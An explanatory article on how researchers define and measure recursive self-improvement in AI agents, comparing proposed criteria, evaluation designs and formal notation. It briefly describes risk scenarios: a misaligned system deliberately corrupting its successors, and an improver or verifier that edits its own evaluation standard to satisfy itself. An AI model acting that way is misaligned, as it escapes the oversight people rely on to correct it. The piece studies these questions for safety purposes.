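# When AI improvements count as recursive self-improvement: independent evaluation, equal resources and formal conditions

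## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which an AI system makes changes that leave it better at making further changes. A system can also get better at its ordinary work, round after round, without getting any better at improving itself. Both processes can produce the same rising scores, so the terms used to describe them need to be precise.

### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's definition

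The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on repetition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a chain in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research.

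Good's premises establish that a better design is possible at each step, but not how much better, and the argument depends on that amount. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the missing quantity as a return on investment and illustrates it with a pile of uranium. Each neutron in the pile leads to the release of k new neutrons on average. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, though the growth can be slow. The first human-made critical pile had k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. In AI, the counterpart of k is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. If that amount is less than one unit, each round gains less than the round before and the system levels off, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". Yudkowsky offers the pile only as a simple analogy, since nobody understands minds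 as well as Enrico Fermi understood neutrons.

The most important distinction for a definition is between weak and strong self-improvement, which Yudkowsky (2002) draws in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. The paper divides any improving process into an improver and a "content base", the material that the improver works on. Evolution works on a pool of genes, and human brains work on a stock of cultural knowledge. Human culture has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes more knowledge easier to acquire, but human brains have stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky calls such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the content also improve the intelligence of the improver. A "seed AI" is a system designed for strong self-improvement. LessWrong's community wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines the term as "making improvements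 on one's own ability of making self-improvements". Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a mathematical version of the same idea, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

An improver can get better by smaller and smaller amounts, or get better once and then stall, so the wiki entry's further claim that each step will yield exponentially more improvement than the last does not follow. Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter more cautiously says that one improvement may make a second possible without making a third possible, and that human programmers would probably dominate the early stages. It is safer to define recursive self-improvement as a rise in the capacity to improve, and to determine the size and duration of that rise by measurement.

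### Three things a coding agent might do

In current usage, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, observing and acting until it reaches a stopping point. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "harness" for everything around the model that turns it into an agent: the standing instructions, tool definitions, stored memory and the code that connects them. One example is an agent that fixes software bugs.

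Suppose a coding agent writes a fix for a bug and runs the project's tests. One test fails, so the agent revises the fix until all of them pass. This is self-correction. It improves the answer, but the agent meets its next bug with the same model and harness as before. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes extra computation spent on one answer, which typically leaves no lasting change after the run, from learning, which alters some state that the system keeps. The agent also needed outside feedback, which came from the failing test. Earlier work reviewed in the survey found that without such feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make a right answer wrong.

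Now suppose the records show that the agent often breaks distant parts of a program because it edits a function without checking what else calls it. An automated procedure reads those records and adds a standing instruction to the harness, telling the agent to list every caller of a function before editing it. This is lasting self-improvement, because the instruction helps with later bugs as well as Tuesday's. The agent is better at fixing bugs, but the procedure that found the missing step works as it did before.

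Recursive self-improvement requires a change in the ability of the procedure that improves the system. Suppose this procedure used to read only the last error message from each failed task before suggesting a change to the harness. Someone, or the system itself, then rewrites it to read the full record of every failure, sort the failures by cause and work on the most common cause. The rewrite fixes no bugs by itself, but it is valuable if the next ten suggestions contain more useful changes than ten from the old procedure would have. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls this a recursive gain, meaning that the successor a system helps to build needs less work to achieve a further improvement of similar size, or gets more improvement out of the same resources. It reserves the name recursive self-improvement for cases where such gains continue along a sequence of systems.

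None of these labels guarantees a benefit. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) points out that keeping a change does not establish that it helps later, and that an improver the system can edit is not necessarily more effective. For example, an edited improver might sort failures into useless categories and do worse than the old one.

These distinctions are harder to draw when the same agent fixes bugs for users and edits its own harness. Because the harness is also code, an agent that learns to check a function's callers before editing it may also get better at editing itself. That single change would then count both as lasting self-improvement and as making the agent a better improver. Many designs for self-improving agents rely on this overlap. It may exist, but it has to be tested, because working out why an agent keeps failing is a different skill from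 repairing a web page.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and similar systems, further distinguishes between whether the system acts better, whether the procedure for teaching it has improved, and whether the improved procedure can go on to improve itself. The last question is separate because a human engineer could supply a much better teaching procedure, and the system could benefit from it for years without ever producing the next one.

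### One round of the loop

Most published systems run a version of the same loop. The task system, which is the model together with its harness, carries out the work. The improver is the procedure that proposes changes to the task system and sometimes to itself. It may be a separate model, the same model under different instructions, or a fixed script that calls a model. The development score is the number that determines which changes the loop keeps.

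Suppose the coding agent currently fixes 40 of the 100 bugs in a practice set (the numbers here are invented). At the start of a round, the improver reads the records of the 60 failures and proposes changes by writing five altered versions of the agent. The loop then scores each version on the same 100 bugs, and the versions fix 37, 39, 40, 43 and 46. In this case, the selection rule is to keep the best version if it beats the current 40, so the version that fixed 46 replaces the old agent. The loop discards the rest, although some systems keep an archive of earlier versions to branch from. The next round starts from the new agent, a step called inheritance. Everything that carries over, including prompts, code, memory, model weights and any change to the improver, makes up one generation.

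So far the only evidence of progress is the score that the loop used to choose. An audit is an evaluation that played no part in choosing changes, checkpoints or settings. Suppose that in a separate set of 100 bugs that the loop has never used, the old agent fixes 40 and the new one fixes 42. Some of the gain of six in the loop's own score was luck, because the loop picked the highest of five noisy results. With only 100 bugs, even the gain of two could easily be chance.

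Even a convincing audit would show only that the final system beats the first, which Chen and colleagues call a product claim. Process claims are that gains accumulate from round to round, that a fresh run of the whole loop reproduces them, or that the improver has become better. A loop whose improver never changes can still deliver a better product, with gains that accumulate and can be reproduced, and many useful systems work this way. Such a loop is not recursive in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires the improver itself to get better.

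### What the loop can change

Systems differ in which parts they are free to alter. In the coding example the options look like this:

| Part | Example of a change | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction to list callers before editing | Every later task that uses the prompt |
| Memory | A note on how one project runs its tests | Later tasks in which the agent looks up the note |
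| Harness code | A new tool that searches the whole project | Every later task that uses the tool |
| Training data | The agent's own successful fixes, saved as examples | Nothing, until someone trains a model on them |
| Model weights | Further training on those examples | Everything the model does, including proposing changes if it also serves as the improver |
| Improver | Reading full failure records in place of error messages | The quality of later proposals |
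| Evaluator | A rule that fixes must also run fast | What counts as better, and so every later choice |

Changes to the harness are the easiest to follow because people can read them, and they accumulate for as long as the system keeps them. Changes to weights have broader effects but are much harder to inspect. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts existing systems by the layer they modify and finds examples at every layer, from systems that revise their own text to those that rewrite their own harness code. It also uses a scale from *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), on which a virus that scrambles its own code is only self-modifying. "Weak RSI" raises performance within a fixed framework, and "strong RSI" raises the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues place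 virtually all current language-model systems in the weak category. This category causes much of the confusion about the term, because it includes the coding agent that gains one new instruction while its improver stays unchanged.

Changing the evaluator causes a different problem. If the practice tests in round five are easier than those in round one, the development score rises even if the agent has not improved. The main distinction in the survey by Chen and colleagues is closely related. They call improvement against a fixed external evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that change both themselves and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside anchor. Yudkowsky's definition depends instead on whether the improver itself gets better. A system whose improver keeps getting better while people hold the tests constant is recursive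 by that definition, but it is not open-ended in the survey's sense because its evaluator is fixed. The improver is the better guide to whether progress will speed up, though the evaluator matters more to whether anyone could detect the change.

### Who does the work, and whether progress speeds up

People also disagree about how much of the work the AI must do. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 whose members soon found that they had to define the term more clearly. Conitzer asks whether it counts as RSI if AI speeds up some steps in building the next model while humans still do others, and remarks that this much already seems true today. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term most broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where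 the gains quickly fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between recursion and autonomy. It describes a process that can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, with no single program rewriting itself, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It uses the term *autonomous* recursive self-improvement when AI systems do most of the work with little human direction. A process can be autonomous without being recursive, or recursive without being autonomous, since a fully automated loop may never improve the system that makes the improvements, while a laboratory full of human engineers may get better at building models with every model it builds.

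A fixed improver gives less reason to expect acceleration than one that improves. It brings the same skill to every round, and its gains tend to shrink once it has found the changes it can find. Acceleration is still possible, though. Human culture accelerated with more or less constant brains, and a loop can also speed up because someone buys more computers or because an early change makes later ones easier. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that even demonstrated gains in the improver over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration, which also depends on how long each generation takes and what resources it needs.

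These distinctions matter for catastrophic risk because the feared scenario is a rapid one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several ways in which RSI could be extremely dangerous: AI capabilities could outrun safety research and society's ability to respond, one misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and larger jumps between models would leave no chance to learn from the harm done by intermediate ones. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes in full Good's sentence about the last invention that people need ever make, including the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Possible responses include speed limits on capability, enforced pauses and outright bans, and each needs a test for when it applies. The RSI label is not enough of a test because researchers now use it for so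 many systems. By October 2026, Chen and colleagues had found 90 studies that tested a loop or system of their own and called it RSI. A rule covering every loop with a rising score would include ordinary prompt-tuning, but requiring a single program to rewrite itself could exclude a company whose models, engineers and evaluators were together getting better at building the next model.

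## Which conditions have been proposed for it?

In 2026, several research groups tried to define which loops count as recursive self-improvement. The loosest proposal sets conditions only on how a loop works. Others require evidence that the system got better, and the strictest require evidence that the improver got better.

### Conditions on how the loop works

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, set out four criteria for what they call recursive self-design:

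- **Inspectable target system.** There is an AI system whose prompts, tools, memory or code someone can inspect and change.
- **Meta-level modifier.** An AI-driven process proposes the changes. Random perturbations and patches written by people do not qualify.
- **Feedback-directed selection.** Results on an external task influence which altered versions the loop keeps.
- **Recursive continuation.** The versions it keeps can serve as starting points for later rounds.

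Li and colleagues regard a changed retry count as weak evidence of recursive self-improvement, because it adjusts a number inside a fixed design, whereas a new editing tool changes how the agent works. ShinkaEvolve, in which language models evolve programs for scientific and algorithmic problems, falls short of the conditions because the engine that evolves the programs stays mostly the same. An agent that raised its score but destroyed its own ability to edit code would fail the condition of recursive continuation. The closest match they find is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to branch from.

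The four criteria do not require an independent evaluator, equal computing budgets, or even that the later system be better. A loop that kept changes because of lucky scores could satisfy them all. Li and colleagues also use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) in two ways. They define it as the broader term, covering any iterative process by which a system improves its own future performance. Yet they conclude that the evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine "does not establish full RSI", because the system's underlying models stay fixed, people wrote its benchmarks and retention rules, and it never modifies its outer search loop.

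*RSI-Env* (2026), which describes an environment where agents train models and edit their own harnesses, uses "recursive continuation" for a slightly stronger condition, in which the updated system continues the research and a further gain follows. In its case study, an agent edits its harness, and its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rises from 82.0% to 85.0%. The edited agent then writes 48 training examples and trains a new model on them, which raises the score to 88.0%. An improved system made the second gain, but the case study does not show whether the original agent would have written equally good examples.

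### Conditions on the gain

Weco, a company that builds AI research agents, proposes a more demanding condition. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's AIDE² system, which has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score on some task, such as training a model. In the outer loop, a second research agent rewrites the first agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if the new version gets better results on hidden data.

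Four criteria guided the experiment. A single run had to produce several accepted rewrites, because a single one could be a fluke. Every version got the same evaluation budget in dollars, which covered its model calls and the cost of running its code, so that gains would reflect a better algorithm rather than more computing. The gains had to hold on tasks that were not used for selection. The discovered agents also had to be compared with a strong baseline, the research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

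The last of these is unusual, but it makes sense for AIDE² because the run began from a deliberately pared-down agent, which may have left some easy improvements to find. It is also relevant to whether the loop can replace human engineering, but not to whether the improver got better, since that could happen in a system still far behind the best human-built one.

Weco had first reported the work in July 2026. Noqta, a Tunisian software firm, says in its summary, *AIDE²* (2026), that Weco distinguished two levels. Level 1, "Net Positive", is a sustained improvement over many steps that generalises, under a fixed budget and against a fair human-built baseline. Level 2, "Ignition", begins when the improved agent is a better improver than what came before. Noqta says AIDE² reached Level 1 but not Level 2. The September paper still uses "ignition" as the name of a test, which was inconclusive,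 in which a discovered agent takes over the outer loop and competes with the agent that had been running it.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat gains on tasks, retained capabilities and improved update procedures as three separate criteria. Their survey has the same main title, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, as the one by Chen, Wang and Qu. Retention is another omission from Weco's list. It matters because gains on target benchmarks can come with regressions elsewhere, as *RSI-Env* reports. Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones.

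### Five claims and the evidence for each

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues list five claims a study might make and match each to the evidence it needs, instead of setting a requirement for using the term "recursive self-improvement".

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the first on held-out tasks, with equal evaluation budgets and a grader independent of the development judge | A higher development score; a count of accepted changes; held-out tasks marked by a grader that shares the development judge's errors |
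| Accumulation | An audit score for every retained round, on one fixed set of tasks | Development scores for every round; an audit at the end only |
| Repeatability | Two or more independent runs of the whole loop, all audited, with the spread between them and a statement of what they estimate | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| Better improver | A swap test: an earlier and a later improver start from the same system with the same budget, and an audit scores what they produce | A better final product; longer runs; the ability to edit the improver; a run with an evolving improver set against one with a frozen improver |
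| Compounding | Repeated swap tests in which the improver's gains grow over a stated period, with the total cost | Accelerating development scores; a few successful rounds |

A later claim in the table can hold even when an earlier one fails. For example, a coding agent might start out fixing 40 of 100 audit bugs and reach 46, 47 and 48 in three separate runs of the loop. That gain is repeatable, but if each run had peaked at 50 in its second round and then slipped to its final score, the gains would not have accumulated. A later improver can also beat an earlier one from a common starting point even though the run that produced it made no progress. Chen and colleagues call the claim of a better improver the distinctively recursive one, since a fixed improver can satisfy the three claims above it in the table.

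The scheme requires less evidence for modest claims. A study that claims only a better product needs evidence only for that. If a second run of the loop is too expensive, researchers can limit their claim to the run they have. Two runs show only that the gain happened twice, so a claim of reliability needs a stated precision and enough runs to reach it. To claim compounding, researchers must name the quantity that grows, such as the improver's advantage or the gain per unit of cost.

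The scheme does not specify which claims a system has to satisfy before anyone should call it recursive. Chen and colleagues say the field aims for retained improvements that enable further ones, "potentially by making the improver itself more effective". Because of the word "potentially", this description also covers loops whose improver never gets better.

### Two definitions and six levels for robots

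Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) set an entry requirement in *Who Improves the Robot?*. They divide a robot into a task system and an improver, and the improver into three stages. One stage adapts the harness, another trains the models, and a third verifies candidate changes and selects the ones to keep. An independent evaluator outside the robot consists of tasks and a scoring rule that the improver cannot read, train on or modify.

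The first definition, physical self-improvement, has three conditions. First, the improver must make at least one lasting change to the models or harness, and no human may write into any part of the system. Second, the gain must depend on what happened when the robot acted, in the real world or in a physics simulator, so changes drawn only from human advice or a learned model's predictions do not count. Third, the final system must score higher than the initial one on the independent evaluator.

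The second definition, physical *recursive* self-improvement, adds two requirements. First, the improver must be able to change its own stages, so that later rounds can use the changed versions. Second, each updated improver must produce a better system than its predecessor does from the same starting generation, experience and budget, and the gain must extend across tasks. The evaluator also judges changes to the verification stage, because without outside evaluation that stage could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting any better.

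Six levels describe how much of this a robot achieves. At L0, the robot either makes no lasting change of its own or depends on people to drive the changes. L1 and L2 cover gains on a single task. Only the task system changes at L1, while the improver changes as well at L2. The same distinction separates L3 from L4, which cover gains across tasks. L5 is L4 plus the comparison between successive improvers.

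Below L5, the levels require only that the final system beat the initial one. A robot could therefore reach L4 with a useless edit to its improver, as long as its other changes produced a gain. However, Zhou and colleagues exclude routine updates, such as refitting a success detector on new data, which does not change the improver because the training procedure stays the same.

The paper describes L5 in two ways. The introduction asks for evidence "that each update yields a larger gain than the previous one". Section 2.3, which sets the criteria for each level, requires only that each updated improver produce a higher-scoring system than its predecessor from the same start and on the same budget, and the formal definition agrees. Suppose a robot completes 40 of 100 test tasks, and that from this state the original improver would take it to 50, the first revision to 52 and the second revision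 to 53. The robot passes the formal test, even though the second revision adds less than the first. It also fits the introduction's wording if "gain" means the gain from that common start, since the gains of 10, 12 and 13 are rising. It may not fit if "gain" means the improvement in each successive round of the robot's actual history, which can shrink as the easy problems run out. The formal criteria do not require those successive gains to grow. They do require every update to beat the one before, which, read literally, disqualifies a robot that makes one bad revision and then recovers.

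By this standard, Zhou and colleagues find no demonstration of physical recursive self-improvement in the work they survey. Other authors number their levels differently. In the rubric of *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), L3 is the top level and means a verified gain in the improver, whereas Zhou and colleagues use L3 for a robot whose improver does not change.

The table compares four of the proposals.

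| Condition | Li and colleagues | Srikanth and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | No | Yes | Yes, for every claim | Yes, from L1 |
| Equal budgets | No | Yes, for every version tested | For the product and improver claims | At L5 |
| Better improver | No | Only for "ignition" | For the improver and compounding claims | At L5 |
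| No changes made by people | AI must propose the changes | Not a criterion | No, but studies must report human repairs | Yes, from L1 |
| Transfer | No | To tasks unused in selection | As far as the claim extends | To different tasks, from L3 |
| Strong human-built rival | No | Yes | No | No |
| Growing gains | No | No | For the compounding claim | No |

### Must the improver change?

The outer agent stayed the same throughout the main AIDE² run. Srikanth and colleagues still call the process recursive self-improvement, because the agent being rewritten is itself a research agent and each accepted rewrite becomes the version that the next step edits. One reasonable argument for this is that a research agent's ordinary work is to improve code by experiment, so an agent that gets more done per dollar may well have become better at the outer loop's job too. The ignition test used three runs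 of 50 steps for each agent and still could not distinguish the two, and Srikanth and colleagues judged a decisive version prohibitively expensive. A definition that required such a test would leave most systems unclassified, because few laboratories could afford to run it.

The opposing argument is that if a fixed improver makes a better product, that is no reason to expect the next search to go better. The case for AIDE² depends on skill at research tasks transferring to the design of research agents. The ignition test checked this directly, but its result was inconclusive, so that transfer is still an assumption.

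The stricter view is better stated, though, as requiring the improver to become more effective rather than to change, since an untouched script may make better proposals when it calls a newly trained model. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* tests effectiveness in two stages. The first, R1, tests whether knowledge from earlier repairs helps the improver deal with new failures. A control run with the same improver but without that knowledge shows how much the knowledge contributed. The second, R2, tests whether the improved improver can go on to improve itself. This is more demanding than a single swap test, which a system could pass by improving its improver once and never again.

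### May people take part?

Every proposal allows people some role. Even Zhou and colleagues need someone outside the robot to build the evaluator and extend it when new tasks arrive. They exclude human edits to the robot and its improver, and keep a system at L0 if its lasting changes depend on people intervening or labelling data during improvement. Li and colleagues let people supply the starting system, the constraints and the evaluation, but require an AI-driven process to propose the successors. Chen and colleagues require only that researchers disclose human repairs.

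AI companies and the press often mean a more autonomous process. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, "full recursive self-improvement" involves systems that can fully build their own successors. Der Spiegel (2026) describes a future in which AI algorithms set their own goals and optimise themselves accordingly.

The best reason to exclude human edits is that they make it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Chen and colleagues describe a 123-round robotics experiment in which people repaired the harness about twice for every skill change that the loop accepted. The robot never succeeded at its target task, but if it had, it would have been hard to tell whether the loop or the repairs were responsible.

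However, a strict ban would place a laboratory at L0 even if each model helped its engineers build the next one faster. The rule makes sense for Zhou and colleagues because they study whether robots can improve without people driving the process. For AI development in general, it seems better to measure human involvement separately, by recording who proposed each change, who approved it and who repaired the system when it broke.

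### Is transfer part of the definition?

All of these proposals except Li and colleagues' require test tasks that the loop did not use for selection. They differ in how unfamiliar those tasks have to be.

Zhou and colleagues define a task as a sequence of skills. Taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are the same task, because the robot grasps the cup in both cases. Taking a cup from inside a closed cabinet is a new task, because the robot has to open the door first. Putting familiar skills in a new order also makes a new task. Zhou and colleagues applied this rule to the evaluations of seven systems and found that five evaluations did not establish improvement across tasks. One of the five was the evaluation of Eureka, which writes reward code for training robots. Eureka optimised a separate reward for each of 29 tasks and tested each result on the same task.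 ASPIRE, by contrast, built a library of skills from short tasks and used it on unseen longer tasks that combine those skills in sequence.

The argument for including transfer is that an improver that helps with only one task may have learned that task but little about improving. Zhou and colleagues add the practical reason that people usually have to re-engineer a fixed improver for new tasks, and a self-updating improver is meant to avoid this.

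Other surveys treat broad transfer differently. According to Zhou and colleagues, Liu and colleagues reserve a higher level for it, while Wang and colleagues treat it as a separate empirical question. Chen and colleagues tie the transfer requirement to the wording of a study's claim, so claiming gains on coding benchmarks requires evidence from coding benchmarks, and claiming gains in open-ended domains requires much more.

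It is better to judge whether a system's improvement is recursive separately from whether it transfers to other tasks. A system that kept getting better at improving its own training code would be recursive in the sense that worried Good, even if it never learned an unrelated task such as opening a cabinet. A transfer requirement also depends on a rule for counting tasks, and Zhou and colleagues' rule is hard to apply to software. For instance, it is unclear whether fixing a memory leak in one programming language takes the same sequence of skills as fixing one in another.

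### Must the gains accelerate?

None of these proposals requires acceleration for recursive self-improvement, although acceleration is the reason for much of the interest in the subject. Chen and colleagues treat compounding as a separate claim. Srikanth and colleagues hypothesise that diminishing returns can turn into accelerating ones only if the discovered agents drive the loop better than the agent that discovered them.

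One argument for including acceleration in the definition is that an improver whose gains keep shrinking may end in Yudkowsky's "fizzle", which has few of the consequences that made recursive self-improvement famous. But the speed of progress depends on more than the improver. Its proposals can get better while the gains per round shrink, because the remaining problems are harder or the system is close to a perfect score.

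Cheryl Wu's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats acceleration as a quantity to estimate. In Wu's models, acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research by 0.8%, and that a 1% increase in research speed makes the next AI 0.9% better (these figures are invented). The original 1% improvement then leads to a further improvement of 0.72%, and the effect shrinks with each pass around the loop. Wu's rough calibration from existing data suggests that the real feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. If the definition required such acceleration, no current system would qualify, even one whose improver had passed every swap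 test.

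## How can improvement be written as an operator, and what can be proved about it?

An operator is a rule that takes an object and returns another of the same kind. A round of improvement can be written as an operator that takes one generation of an AI system and returns the next. Writing the round in symbols requires researchers to state which parts of the system may change, and makes some claims about improvement precise enough to prove.

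### The update equation

Zhou and colleagues write the generation that a robot keeps after k rounds as a list of four items:

Sₖ = (Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ, Dₖ)

The notation is not specific to robots, so we can use the coding agent as the example again. The task system consists of Θ (theta), the weights of the models that carry out tasks, and H, the harness around them. Φ (phi) is the improver. D is the stored experience: records of past tasks and past attempts at improvement. S₀ is the state of the system at the start of the period for which someone claims an improvement.

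In each round the task system first does some work, and the records of that work turn Dₖ into Dₖ₊₁. The improver then produces the rest of the next generation:

(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

Φₖ appears twice on the right-hand side, outside the brackets as the procedure that runs and inside them as the material it edits. A program can do this by opening the file that contains its own source code and saving a new version while the old one is still running.

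Ordinary self-improvement changes Θ, H and D but keeps Φ the same in every round, while recursive self-improvement changes Φ too. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that uses the same symbol, calls a loop recursive when it also changes Φₖ, and finds few systems that do this. That condition is easy to check, but even a harmful edit to the improver would satisfy it.

Zhou and colleagues therefore add a score, J(Θ, H), which is the task system's result on the independent evaluator. J does not take Φ as an argument because the improver does not carry out the tasks, so an improver can be scored only through the systems it produces. Ordinary self-improvement requires J to rise above its value at S₀. Recursive self-improvement also requires each Φₖ to outperform Φₖ₋₁ when both start from the same generation with the same experience and budget.

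Two runs of the coding agent show the difference. Both start from S₀, which fixes 40 of 100 audit bugs. One run keeps its first improver, and the other lets the improver rewrite itself. The numbers are invented and contain no noise.

| Round | Improver in the fixed run | Score | Improver in the changing run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | 40 | None yet | 40 |
| 1 | Φ₀ | 46 | Φ₀ | 46 |
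| 2 | Φ₀ | 48 | Φ₁ | 50 |
| 3 | Φ₀ | 49 | Φ₂ | 53 |

The scores are equal after round 1 because Φ₀ improved the task system in both runs. In the changing run it also rewrote itself as Φ₁, but that cannot affect the score until round 2, so a single round cannot show a recursive gain. In round 2 both improvers start from the same task system and experience, and the score reaches 50 with Φ₁ and 48 with Φ₀. If their budgets were equal, Φ₁ is the better improver.

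Round 3 is harder to interpret because Φ₂ starts from a system that scores 50 and Φ₀ from one that scores 48, so the final difference of four points includes a two-point lead that Φ₁ provided. To test Φ₂, a researcher would have to run Φ₁ again on the system that scored 50. If Φ₁ also reached 53, the second rewrite added nothing, even though the score kept rising.

The notation has a gap when one model both carries out the tasks and proposes the changes. Zhou and colleagues include in Φ only the parts that the system uses solely for improvement, so a shared model belongs to Θ. If training makes that model better at proposing changes, the improver gets better while Φ stays the same. The recursive condition would also miss this gain, because both improvers it compares start from the same generation and so use the same model. This affects the many coding agents that use one model for both jobs.

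Other papers divide the system differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent by its weights θ and its scaffolding Σ (the harness), and defines improvement as an operator that acts on this pair. The operator is not part of the pair, so the pair does not separately record a change in the improver. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) splits the improver into two parts. The part that decides what to change may itself change, but the part that decides whether a change was good must stay fixed, where the improver cannot modify it. Zhou and colleagues allow both parts to change, so they need another judge outside the system.

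### A better learner, a better procedure, a better improver

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* uses three levels where Zhou and colleagues use two. A learner L carries out tasks, and J(L) is its score on a protected test. A learning procedure P improves the learner, and P(L) is the learner it produces from L on a fixed budget. The procedure has four parts, which choose the experience to collect, evaluate the outcomes, select the training data and apply the update. An improver I takes a history of failures F and returns a revised procedure, I(F).

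In the coding example, L is the agent that fixes bugs, P is the routine that reads the agent's failures and edits its harness, and I is whatever redesigns P. Zhou and colleagues would put both P and I inside Φ. The extra level distinguishes a better P, which a human engineer could supply, from a better I.

Each level has its own inequality. L₀ is a shared starting learner, J(P) is short for J(P(L₀)), and I₀ and I₁ are the improver before and after it gains knowledge from earlier repairs.

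| Claim | Inequality | What a researcher has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Better learner | J(L′) > J(L) | The old and new agents on one test |
| Better procedure | J(P′) > J(P) | Each procedure on its own copy of L₀, then the test on the two agents that result |
| Better improver | J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F)) | Each improver on the same new failures, each resulting procedure on a copy of L₀, then the test |

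One claim falls between the first two rows and concerns something the system has saved, such as a file of notes. If the same procedure produces a better learner with the notes than without them, the notes have a "later-learning benefit", although neither the procedure nor the improver has changed.

The work needed for evaluation rises quickly down the table. Evaluating a learner only requires running the test, while comparing two improvers requires two complete learning runs before the test can begin. For robots, each entry in an improver's history also requires at least one round of learning with physical trials, so these histories grow slowly.

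The third row is the condition that the paper calls R1. Its second condition, R2, is that the better improver can also improve itself. Suppose I₁ leads to an agent that fixes 50 bugs. I₁ then uses its acquired knowledge to revise itself, and the revised improver leads to an agent that fixes 54. Researchers also have I₁ revised without that knowledge, and this version leads to an agent that fixes 52. R2 holds because 54 is higher than both 50 and 52. If the version revised without the knowledge had also led to 54, self-revision would have worked, but the acquired knowledge would have contributed nothing. The comparison is simple to run when the knowledge is stored in a memory file, a prompt or code, because researchers can restore the earlier copy. When training has put the knowledge into the improver's weights, researchers need to design a separate control.

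### Generalized Agent Iteration

These notations describe particular kinds of loop. *Generalized Agent Iteration* (Tang et al., 2026) proposes a framework that covers both recursive self-improvement and older forms of machine learning. It starts from generalized policy iteration, a standard account of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. The learner evaluates its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, then changes it to do better, and repeats. The theory of this cycle is well understood only when the update rule and the standard of evaluation both lie outside the agent.

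Tang and colleagues keep the cycle but replace the policy with the whole agent, defined as the set of components that the process can modify. A system counts as ordinary policy iteration if the improving mechanism is outside the agent, and as recursive self-improvement if it is inside. It is also classed as "anchored", subject to "goal drift" or "fully self-referential", depending on where the standard of evaluation comes from. A coding agent that rewrites its own improver and is evaluated on bugs that people chose would be recursive and anchored. It would become less anchored if it also began to write the tests used to evaluate it.

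Anyone who knows how a system works can answer both questions without running an experiment, which makes it easy to compare very different systems. But the answers don't measure gain, so an agent whose edits to itself do nothing has the same position as one whose edits work well.

The framework also assumes that people can agree on what counts as part of the agent. If a coding agent sends its data to a training service on another company's servers, the answer to the first question depends on whether the service is part of the agent. Zhou and colleagues offer a workable rule, under which an outside process belongs to the system when the improver calls it and it writes into the next generation.

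### A rate of improvement

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, proposes a framework that does yield a number. It describes one round as three steps:

1. A generator produces a batch of attempts at tasks, using the current parameters θ.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a weight, according to an internal score.
3. An updater changes θ on the basis of the weighted attempts.

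Chojecki fits many known methods into this pattern, including AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and coding agents that debug their own programs. The internal score only guides the updates. A separate battery of tests measures success and gives a capability score F(θ).

The self-improvement coefficient κ (kappa) is the rate at which F changes as the system uses a resource r, such as compute, so κ = dF/dr along the path of the updates. To estimate it, researchers run the battery before and after the updates, with a fixed compute budget. If the coding agent's score rises from 40 to 46 with 200 hours of processor time, the estimate is 0.03 points per hour.

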